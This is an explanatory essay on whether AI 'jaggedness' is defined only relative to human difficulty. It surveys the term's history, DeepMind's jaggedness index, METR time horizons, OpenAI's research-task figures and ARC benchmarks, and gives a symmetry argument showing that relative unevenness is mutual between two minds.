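# Is AI jaggedness only defined relative to what humans find difficult?

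## What does it mean to call AI capability jagged?

AI jaggedness is unevenness in how well a single system does across different tasks. People mostly apply the word to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can attempt almost anything a user can put into words. A jagged model might write a sound business plan and then fail at a task that its user considers much easier. The user is judging by what people find easy, which leaves open whether the unevenness is a property of the model or comes from comparing it with people, who might look just as uneven to a different kind of mind.

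The word "jagged" presupposes that a system can do many kinds of things. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and can do nothing else, yet hardly anyone calls it jagged. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who has written about AI jaggedness since 2023, on this comparison. Mollick granted that calculators are also superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others, but he argued that the newer models differ because they perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained them on.

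### History of the term

The term began with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reported two randomised experiments with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants worked without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in how to prompt it. About half of them developed ideas for new products, a job split into 18 tasks. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks on average, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work of more than 40% higher quality than the control group's. The other half had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews. The researchers had selected this problem to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, and the consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

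In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues described this pattern as a "jagged technological frontier". AI easily does the tasks inside the frontier but can't do those outside it, "though seemingly similar in difficulty level". This definition doesn't specify who finds the tasks similar. When Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Organization Science* under the same title, they made the human comparison explicit, describing jaggedness as a departure from "expectations based on human capabilities". In their illustration of the frontier, a dashed line marks tasks that human knowledge workers perceive as roughly equal in difficulty.

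The experiments support less than the phrase suggests. They measured people working with GPT-4, never GPT-4 alone. The researchers also chose tasks to fall on either side of the frontier, so the results show a difference between the two sides but not how jagged the line between them was. Human difficulty wasn't the only source of surprise, either. According to the 2023 paper, some language models struggled with basic maths, which seems like it should be easy for a machine because older computers do it well.

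On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI and former head of self-driving technology at Tesla, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a social media post. His example was a model that could solve complex maths problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026) reports in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that Mollick, a co-author of the consulting study, replied within three minutes with a link to the study, and that Karpathy conceded he might have come across it before.

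Karpathy's version described the AI itself as jagged, rather than the line between helpful and harmful uses of AI. It still relied on a comparison with humans. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, quotes him as saying that some things work extremely well "by human standards" and others fail catastrophically, "again by human standards". Metz reported in April 2026 that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others had listed in 2024 and early 2025 were already gone.

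Karpathy added a contrast with the human brain, in which many kinds of knowledge and problem-solving ability are "highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. This idea is separate from a mismatch in difficulty. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay on the limits of language models, bases its definition on this contrast: in people, one skill often predicts similar skills, while a model may excel at one problem and fail at another like it. One can test any system for this pattern without directly comparing it to humans, but someone has to decide which problems are similar. In the essay's example, a model answers a question in one wording but struggles with another that is equivalent "to a human".

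### Karpathy's picture

In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published in December, Karpathy (2025) reproduced a drawing that had circulated on social media and whose original post he could no longer find. The drawing shows human intelligence in blue and AI intelligence in red. *Jagged intelligence*, a blog post by Overconfidence Effect, describes the drawing as two star shapes that have different starting points. Neither shape contains the other, and the red one is growing. Karpathy wrote that he liked this version because it shows that "human intelligence is also jagged in its own different way".

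That is a real change from the 2024 wording. If human performance is the standard, then humans can't be jagged, because their distance from themselves is zero on every task. The blogger at Overconfidence Effect likewise says that people don't notice their own unevenness because they use themselves as the unit of measure. To draw the blue shape as a star, the artist needed some other scale on which human abilities are uneven. Karpathy's caption doesn't give one, which is fair for a joke that he finds instructive, but a serious claim that humans are jagged would still need one.

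Karpathy's short post *The space of minds* treats animal intelligence, including that of humans, as a single point or little cloud in a large space of possible minds, and calls language models "a lot more spiky/jagged" than animals. He attributes the difference to the pressures that shaped each. Animals evolved among rivals and predators and had to handle many tasks at once. Failing at any of them could mean death, which pushed animals towards general competence. A language model faces no such threat when it fails at an odd little task, and its abilities depend on what its training happened to cover. In his year-end review, Karpathy adds that abilities spike around subjects such as maths and code, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model automatically.

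This plausibly explains why models would be more uneven than animals. But comparing their unevenness requires a common scale, which can't be distance from human performance, because humans would then be the least uneven by definition. So Karpathy needs a measure that isn't based on human performance, or at least an argument that holds under many different measures.

### What the word covers in late 2026

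In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick described jaggedness as a poor fit between what AI can do and "our human intuition of the difficulty of the task". By November 2026 his examples had changed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review of Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026) called the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He thought it fell short because it was still jagged, but the jaggedness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", and he found it harder to describe.

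In one test, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading. He wanted something fun that would teach people about poetry. Fable did the research, writing, design and coding, covered all 35 major works on Auden's list, and used other AI agents to criticise the text and check it against the sources. Mollick looked for major errors and found none. But the first version was "accurate and joyless", a fifteen-week course website with tests. Fable produced a children's game about ringing bells when it was told to make something beautiful. It also wrote confident readings of the poems that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but identified none of them unprompted.

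Mollick wasn't sure whether the Auden result reflected a weakness in the AI, a difference in taste, or his own failure to say what he wanted. In the 9.11 and 9.9 example, the answer was wrong and anyone could check it, so human judgement was needed only to call the question easy. The Auden score depends on human taste even before anyone asks how hard the task was, because it takes a reader to find a website joyless.

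Mollick's business test is even harder to interpret. He asked Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter telling equipment sales representatives about upcoming public park and water projects, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped before the launch, partly because the infrastructure the plan relied on didn't exist yet, and he doubts that the model could run a business consistently on its own. But he would also have questions for any human who promised the same thing on those terms. One could call the gap between planning and running a business jagged, but it isn't jagged by the human standard if people also find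 planning much easier.

### Tasks, profiles and yardsticks

A *task* is a piece of work with a way of scoring the result. A system's *capability profile* is the list of its scores over a set of tasks. The table below gives profiles for two imaginary systems and the scores of an average adult. All the numbers are invented.

| Task | Steps a computer needs | Average adult | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
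| Tell whether a photograph shows a cat | 1,000,000 | 95 | 80 | 95 |
| Find the way through a printed maze | 1,000 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Repeat 30 words after one hearing | 30 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Multiply two six-digit numbers mentally | 100 | 5 | 80 | 5 |

Judging which system is more jagged requires a *yardstick*, meaning whatever makes scores on different tasks comparable. By raw scores, System B is clearly more jagged, since its results range from 5 to 95 while System A scores 80 on every task. But 80 on a test of cat photographs may not be the same achievement as 80 on a test of mental multiplication.

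Suppose the yardstick is the average adult, so that each score becomes a distance from the adult's score. System A is now 15 points behind on cats, 10 ahead on mazes, 60 ahead on word lists and 75 ahead on multiplication, a range of 90 points. System B is level with the adult on everything and has a range of zero. This is *human-relative jaggedness*, the spread of a system's scores after each has been expressed as a distance from human performance, and by this measure the two systems have changed places. (Raw scores are a yardstick too, and not an innocent one. Whoever writes the multiplication test can lower everyone's marks by adding digits.)

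The adult column also measures how hard each task is. Difficulty inferred from a group's performance is *extrinsic difficulty*, and it changes with the group, which could be adults, children, crows or other AI systems. If trained mental calculators who score 95 replace the average adult in the bottom row, System A's lead of 75 points becomes a deficit of 15, even though its own score is the same.

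*Intrinsic difficulty* comes from the task itself, such as its size or the amount of computation needed to solve it. The step counts in the second column are a crude example. By that measure, the cat photograph is by far the hardest task, yet System B does best on it and fails at two tasks that need a hundred steps or fewer. The average adult has identical scores, so counting steps makes the adult look jagged too, as in Karpathy's drawing. The table doesn't show whether a step count really counts as difficulty.

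### Three claims that get run together

Someone who says that jaggedness is "only relative to humans" could mean any of three things.

1. *The wording claim*: people define the word "jagged" by comparison with humans.
2. *The measurement claim*: the amount of jaggedness that a researcher finds changes with the yardstick.
3. *The no-fact claim*: apart from a choice of yardstick, there is no fact about how uneven a system is.

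The history of the term supports the wording claim fairly well. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, Karpathy in 2024 and Mollick all include human expectations or standards in their definitions. The main exception is the idea that a model's skills fail to predict one another. The invented table shows that the measurement claim can be true, but only real data can show how much the choice of yardstick matters in practice.

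Neither implies the no-fact claim. James Watt defined horsepower by comparing steam engines with working horses, so a wording claim about horsepower is true. But an engine delivers a certain amount of energy per second whether or not there are any horses, and engineers can state the same quantity in watts. In the same way, the wording claim can be true of jaggedness while the no-fact claim is false. By contrast, a person is foreign only in relation to some country, and without countries there would be no foreignness left to measure in better units. The dispute over jaggedness is largely about whether the word is more like "horsepower" or "foreign".

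"Uneven" could be ambiguous between two real properties, even though the measurement claim might seem to favour foreignness. Switching from raw scores to human-relative ones reverses the order of System A and System B. This is more than a change of units, since converting horsepower to watts never changes which of two engines is more powerful. But an order can also reverse when one word has two meanings. A lead ball is bigger than a beach ball by weight and smaller by volume, and both weight and volume are real.

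Anyone who defends the no-fact claim therefore has to argue that no measure of unevenness is more legitimate than any other. A single good measure would refute the claim, provided that its construction doesn't depend on what people find hard.

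## How do current measurements use human performance as the yardstick?

Most attempts to measure the unevenness of AI systems use people as the yardstick. Some researchers report how far a system's scores are from the human average. Others measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, or build tests from tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. Each method reveals something about AI systems, but a researcher using any of them can make the same system look more or less jagged.

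### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a formula that reduces a model's jaggedness to a single number. The team, at Google DeepMind, calculates it in three steps:

1. For each task, subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The result is the number of standard deviations between the model and the average person.
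2. Clip extreme results. With a limit of 3, anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3, so that one vastly superhuman skill can't swamp the rest.
3. Take the standard deviation of the clipped results across all the tasks. This is the *jaggedness index*.

An index of zero means that the model is equally far from the average person on every task, whether it is much better than people or much worse.

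The worked example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics contest for American school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. On AIME, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On ARC, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below average. With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the model's two scores in standard deviations, or 1.50 here.

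The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 on AIME and 75% on ARC, or 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above average, which gives it an index of 0.91. Morris and colleagues interpret the drop of about 0.6 as Gemini becoming smoother, but they stress that two tests can only illustrate the method.

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept", because people perceive an AI as jagged to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from their own. Under their formula, the average human has a jaggedness index of exactly zero. They accept that even large groups of people are better at some skills than others, but a model with the same strengths and weaknesses counts as smooth.

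Individual people are also uneven by this measure. Suppose that human scores on two tests each follow a bell curve and are uncorrelated. Then about one person in five would have an index of at least 0.91, the figure for Gemini 3 Pro, and about one in thirty would reach Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50. If the correlation were 0.5, the proportions would be about one in fourteen and one in four hundred. Averaging over many people removes this unevenness. The average person is therefore unusually smooth, and comparing a single model with that average makes an index of 0.91 seem less human than it is.

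### Changing the humans

The index depends on how much people's scores vary, which has nothing to do with the model. If people's ARC scores had varied half as much, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be about 2.04 standard deviations below the human average instead of 1.02, and its index would rise from 1.50 to about 2.0. Gemini 3 Pro's index would fall, because its ARC score is above the human average and would be more standard deviations above it, closer to the model's maths result.

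The example also compares the models with two different groups of people. Students qualify for AIME by doing well in an earlier contest, and Morris and colleagues treat them as experts, while the ARC figures come from ordinary adults. The table below shows the effect of using the same kind of person for both tests. Its last two rows use invented figures for ordinary adults, who average 1 out of 15 on AIME with a standard deviation of 1.5, and for puzzle experts, who average 95% on ARC with a standard deviation of 5 points.

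| People used for comparison | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Contestants on AIME, ordinary adults on ARC (published) | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| The same, with half the spread on ARC | 2.01 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary adults on both | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Experts on both | 2.49 | 2.64 |

In the last row, the order of the two models reverses. Gemini 3 Pro nearly doubled its predecessor's ARC score, but both models are so far below the experts that clipping sets both ARC results to −3. The models then differ only in maths, where the newer one scores slightly better, and this makes it look more jagged. Without clipping, Gemini 3 Pro would still be the smoother model. Morris and colleagues admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary, and suggest tying it to a human percentile or using a method based on medians instead.

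Given the other figures, no possible spread of ARC scores among ordinary adults would make Gemini 3 Pro the more jagged model. The amount of jaggedness depends heavily on the human data, while the published direction of change holds under some choices about those data but not others.

The formula works less well on tasks that no human can do. Nobody can multiply two fifty-digit numbers mentally in one second, so the human average and standard deviation on that task are both zero. If a model also scores zero, its result is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If a model succeeds even 1% of the time, its result is infinitely far above the human average, and clipping reduces it to 3, the same score a perfect model gets. Morris and colleagues mention tasks that humans can't do as a reason for clipping, but clipping only keeps the score finite and doesn't make it a measure of how good the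 model is.

Tasks that nearly everyone can do cause a similar problem. If people average 99% on a task with a standard deviation of 1 point, a model that scores 96% is already at the limit of −3, the same value as a model that scores zero. Many of the famous examples of jaggedness, such as deciding whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, are roughly this kind of task, so the index is least informative about the failures that made people start using the word.

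The index also depends on which tasks are included. If AIME were split into four maths tests with identical results while ARC remained a single test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would fall from 1.50 to 1.20. Morris and colleagues consider several kinds of list, from ten or twenty broad cognitive abilities to a European catalogue of about 14,000 occupational skills. They warn that a list of human cognitive abilities may leave out important skills that only machines have. A jaggedness index based on such a list would miss some of the highest peaks in AI performance.

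### Human working time

The best-known measure of AI progress that uses people differently comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a human expert four hours, though the model itself may take much more or less time.

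To calculate a model's time horizon, METR pays people with relevant expertise to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the model the same tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, so that each doubling of the time counts as an equal step. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

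METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) rates tasks by how long they take humans, because models often seemed to have the knowledge for each step of a job but struggled to string many steps together. Human completion time also strongly predicted whether models succeeded. The models of early 2025 almost always completed the shortest tasks and became less reliable as tasks got longer. This is an empirical finding, since the success rate would have stayed flat across task lengths if human difficulty and machine difficulty were unrelated.

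A time horizon doesn't measure jaggedness by itself. One model might complete every task up to an hour long and none beyond it, while another completes 60% of one-minute tasks and 40% of sixty-hour tasks. Both would have a horizon of one hour, but the second is far more jagged relative to human working time, because it fails many tasks that are very short for people and completes many that are very long.

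Time horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, opened with the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon it gave as 4 hours and 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

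Progress looks different outside software. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement from the November update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither result is in hours, so we can't calculate how many times shorter a model's horizon is for judgement than for coding. The first result is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the staff would consider a human colleague's design useful.

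Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the size of a gap of this kind by comparing horizons at 80% success on METR-style benchmark tasks with those on real research work inside AI companies. The benchmark horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam had to estimate the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on a general index of capabilities, but the error in that step would have to be enormous to close the gap.

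Models can do a benchmark task that takes humans a long time, yet fail a much shorter one in an office. Their abilities may be very jagged, or an hour of human work may not represent the same difficulty in both places, and we can't tell which from the data. A benchmark task comes with clear instructions and a definite test of success. An employee who spends an hour on a task at work may be using knowledge of the company's code and colleagues that took months to learn, and the measurement doesn't count those months.

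### How good is the clock?

Human working time is also an uneven measure of AI difficulty within METR's own tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems passed it, then compared these estimates with human times.

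The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the AI systems than a typical 2-minute one. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both horizons grew tenfold.

This failure is limited. Outside the flat stretch, tasks that take people longer are still harder for AI, and the average relationship doesn't suggest that the human order of difficulty reverses. But a researcher who treats human time as an even scale would be surprised by a model that handles two-minute and thirty-minute tasks equally well, even though this is normal for the AI systems in the data.

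The human times are uncertain. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about the human data. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version.

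That stability helps in measuring how fast AI is improving, because an error that affects every model equally cancels out of a trend. It doesn't help as much with jaggedness, which involves comparing one kind of task with another. If METR happened to recruit unusually fast people for coding tasks and unusually slow ones for data analysis, and each error were as large as a factor of 2.3, a model with equal horizons in the two fields would seem about five times better at data analysis.

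The longest tasks often have no measured human completion time. In the January 2026 version of its test, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the rest. As models improve, a growing share of the useful comparisons will depend on estimates of how long a task would take a person.

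### OpenAI's figures for research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier" after a phrase from Mollick and his co-authors, measures the uneven performance of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which means watching a model while it learns and noticing problems. They completed only an estimated 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

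OpenAI also grouped tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. Agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

The gap between 79% and 25% is jaggedness relative to human working time only if the two kinds of task take people equally long, which the percentages alone don't show. If checking on a training run takes a person twenty minutes and writing serving code takes two days, a system whose success rate falls smoothly as tasks take people longer would also do better at the first.

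The figures for task length allow a rough test of this explanation. Tasks in the longer group take people about twice as long as those in the shorter group, and the success rate falls from 46% to 35%. On the kind of S-shaped curve that METR uses, the fall from 79% for monitoring to 25% for serving code is a little more than five times as large a step. Serving-code tasks would therefore have to take people about 40 times as long as monitoring tasks for length to explain the whole difference. That is possible, since some checks take minutes and some programming jobs take a week, but it is unlikely, and the calculation assumes that length has the same effect for every kind of work. More likely, length explains part of the gap, and agents are also better at monitoring than at serving code when the tasks take people the same amount of time.

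Even then, the result is about human time. An engineer who monitors a training run for three hours may spend most of that time waiting. If so, the monitoring involves much less thinking than three hours of programming, and the agents' unevenness partly reflects treating those hours as equal.

### The calculator objection

A task that takes a person longer is not necessarily harder for a machine. In long multiplication, for example, a person multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other. Two six-digit numbers therefore require 36 small multiplications, while a twelve-digit number times a two-digit number requires only 24 and is usually quicker for a person.

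A calculator with room for twelve digits can correctly multiply any two six-digit numbers, because the product always fits. It fails when multiplying a twelve-digit number by a two-digit number, because the product has at least thirteen digits, even though a person would solve this problem faster than the first.

A researcher could still give the calculator a time horizon by collecting multiplication problems, timing people on them, and fitting a curve. If all the problems had short answers, the calculator would pass every one and its horizon would have no upper limit. If the researcher added many problems that pair a very long number with a short one, the horizon would drop sharply. The curve would mostly reflect the researcher's mix of problems. The calculator would also look jagged when measured by human working time, since it would fail some quick problems and pass some slow ones, even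 though it follows the simple rule of succeeding whenever the answer fits.

METR found that the time a task takes humans predicts whether language models succeed at it, which is evidence against treating the models like calculators. Language models learned largely from human writing, and many of their tasks consist of steps that can each go wrong, so longer tasks tend to be harder for them too. Human time doesn't predict a calculator's success, but that shows only that the relationship has to be checked for each kind of system and task. The relationship is weak in the flat stretch of Fithian's data.

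### Tests that start from a gap

The ARC series of puzzles uses human performance at an earlier stage, when its makers choose the tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and artificial general intelligence, which the makers define as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. That definition goes back to the theory of intelligence of François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the original test. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, consists of small interactive games with no instructions. The makers set the difficulty by testing the games on people, and people can solve all of them.

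This choice makes sense if the goal, as the definition implies, is to match human learning, because games that no human can learn are irrelevant and games that AI already plays well don't show what AI still lacks. But it means that a new version of the test starts with people ahead, whatever the overall balance of abilities between people and AI.

Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, people and a machine can both do 25, only people can do another 25, only the machine can do another 25, and neither can do the rest. A test made from the tasks that only people can do would give people 100% and the machine zero, while a test made from the tasks that only the machine can do would give the opposite result. Both tests would be accurate about the tasks in them, but neither would show that people and the machine can each do 50 of the 100 tasks. To measure how uneven the machine's abilities are, a researcher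 would have to sample tasks without first checking who can do them.

The gap in the ARC tests has since mostly closed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private version of ARC-AGI-2 in the results announced on 4 December. The best score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on it under one set of conditions. ARC Prize found that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100%.

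Scores depend heavily on those conditions. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and its best score was 62.7%. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that also preserved its earlier reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations so that it could keep using them. OpenAI had noticed the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company says it was puzzled that a model that had solved longstanding problems in mathematics did so badly at puzzle games. Keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled the score. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with the new settings.

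A model that proves theorems but can't get past the first level of a simple game is among the most jagged examples in the literature. Much of that contrast arose because the test made the model discard its own reasoning between moves, which human players don't have to do. Comparing models with people therefore requires deciding what to compare. Morris and colleagues raise the same issue when they distinguish a model on its own from a complete system with tools, and they note that their index compares a model on its own with unaided people. Test conditions can produce a low point in a model's profile as easily as the choice of tasks can.

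A score near 100% on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't mean GPT-6 Astra is smooth either. Because people can solve every game, the test can show where the model is behind them but gives little information about how far ahead it is elsewhere. A model could match people on every ARC game and still far surpass them in mathematics or programming, which would count as severe jaggedness on the index that Morris and colleagues propose.

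## Do any two different minds look uneven to each other?

Researchers could run these comparisons in the other direction, using a model as the standard for people. People would then have the odd peaks and gaps. According to the symmetry argument, neither direction is more correct, so the unevenness is a property of the comparison and not of the AI system. For the simplest measure of relative jaggedness, the symmetry follows from arithmetic.

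### The gap is the same from both sides

Suppose a person scores 60 on one task and 70 on another, while a model scores 90 and 40. Compared with the person, the model is 30 points ahead on the first task and 30 behind on the second, a range of 60 points. The range is the same when the person is compared with the model, because the person is 30 points behind on the first task and 30 ahead on the second.

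The same happens with any two profiles. If A and B are lists of scores on the same tasks, then B − A is the list A − B with every sign reversed. Reversing the signs turns the highest difference into the lowest but doesn't change how far apart the differences are, so

spread of (A − B) = spread of (B − A)

whether one measures spread by the range or by the standard deviation.

The standard deviation of A − B is the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the *shapes* of the two profiles. A profile's shape is what remains after subtracting the mind's average from each of its scores. The person and the model both average 65, so the person's shape is −5 and +5, the model's is +25 and −25, and the distance between them is 30. The distance is zero when the shapes match, even if one mind is far better at everything.

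Relative jaggedness is a distance between two minds. Like the distance between London and Paris, it describes the pair rather than either one alone.

The jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues propose is symmetric only as long as its unit comes from human scores. Suppose we instead treat the two Gemini models in their example as the population and score humans against them. The models average 13.73 on the AIME maths contest, with a standard deviation of 0.53, and 58% on the ARC puzzles, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The average human contestant is then about 14 standard deviations below the models in maths, which the index clips to −3, and the average adult is 0.36 above them on the puzzles. That gives humans an index of 1.68, higher than either Gemini model's when scored against humans. Two models from one company are a poor reference population, but any group with closely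 bunched scores would make outsiders look extreme in the same way.

Two minds can be equally uneven relative to each other even if one is more unusual within a group. If a second person scores 65 on both tasks, the standard deviation of the differences is 5 between the two people but 25 or 30 between the model and either person, so the model is the odd one out. If ten similar models joined the group, the people would be the unusual ones. Coey (2026) writes in *On Jaggedness* that humans are jagged relative to each other too, but that AI might be jagged in an alien way that human institutions aren't built to handle. Schools, courts and employers developed around humans, so an AI's difference from humans matters to them even though the difference is mutual.

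### What rescaling can flatten

The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a drawing by Mollick in which human capability is a circle and AI capability is a jagged line that crosses it. Human capability is a circle because the drawing uses human performance as the unit on every task. If AI performance were the unit instead, AI capability would be the circle and human capability would be jagged. In the version Karpathy liked, both shapes were stars.

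In the two-task example, multiplying every score on the second task by the same number doesn't change who did better on it, but it can flatten either profile.

| Scoring of the second task | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| As it was | 60 and 70 | 90 and 40 |
| Multiplied by 6/7 | 60 and 60 | 90 and 34 |
| Multiplied by 9/4 | 60 and 158 | 90 and 90 |

No rescaling can flatten both the person's scores and the model's, even if "rescaling" covers any change to a task's scores that keeps them in the same order, including stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another. If a rescaling did flatten both, the person would be at one level on both tasks and the model at another. The model wins the first task, so its level would have to be higher than the person's. But the person wins the second task, so the model's level would also have to be lower than the person's, which is a contradiction.

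The same reasoning applies to groups of any size. Rescaling can flatten every member of a group at once if and only if all the tasks rank the members in the same order, with ties in the same places. If rescaling puts each member at a single level across all tasks, those levels give the same order on every task. Rescaling never changes who is ahead, so every task must have had that order from the start. Conversely, if the tasks agree on the order, replacing each score with its rank from the bottom gives the weakest member 1 on every task, the next member 2, and so on.

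Two different minds must look uneven to each other only when each is better than the other at some task. A grandmaster who beats a beginner at every form of chess may have a bigger lead in some forms than in others, but rescaling the scores for each form can make both players look even. With a long enough list of tasks, though, almost any two people, including siblings, would each be better at something.

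Rescaling never changes which of two minds does better on a given task. In Mollick's drawing, this comparison appears as the stretches where one line is outside the other and the points where they cross. In Coey's toy model of production, a job consists of several tasks that must all succeed, and a manager gives each one to whoever does it better. If the scores in the example are percentage chances of success, the person completes the whole job 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7) and the model 36% (0.9 × 0.4). If the model does the first task and the person the second, they succeed 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7). To divide the work, the manager needs to know only who is better at each task, not which of the two is jagged.

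Scores on different tasks can be rescaled freely only if they have no meaningful unit in common, and sometimes they do have one. Suppose both tasks are multiplying six-digit numbers, printed in black for the first and blue for the second, and the scores are percentages of problems solved. Multiplying the blue scores by 9/4 would be absurd, because a percentage point means the same thing in both colours. The model's 90 and 40 are uneven even without a person to compare them with, and more uneven than the person's 60 and 70. The symmetry argument fails in cases like this, although people may be uneven in this way too, since human reasoning also varies with wording.

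Most comparisons are less clear, because each test's writer decides how hard it is. Anyone who wants to rule out rescaling the two scores has to show that they share a unit, and expressing both as percentages isn't enough to show that.

### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a philosophical version of the symmetry argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They reject what they call the linear model of intelligence, in which all minds can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single scale from less to more intelligent. As the result about groups shows, if all minds ranked in the same order on every task, that order would be the scale. Otherwise, someone has to decide which tasks count for more, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any such decision is arbitrary.

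They propose describing minds as *familiar* or *strange* instead. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it thinks like us, which they call "a similarity relation". They acknowledge that the terms are centred on humans, but prefer them to a scale that looks objective but favours what humans happen to do well. They also ask who "us" refers to. To someone in a rich Western country, a hunter-gatherer's intelligence is less familiar than a neighbour's. To most college students, a person who can instantly name the weekday of any date in the past century is stranger than their dormmates. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is the strangest intelligence people have met so far.

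*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) similarly treats a jagged profile as "precisely a description of a non-human-like profile". But strangeness is broader than jaggedness. Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish outward familiarity (acting like us) from inward familiarity (doing so by the same mental processes). A model that scored exactly like the average person on every task would have no human-relative jaggedness, but it could still be inwardly very strange.

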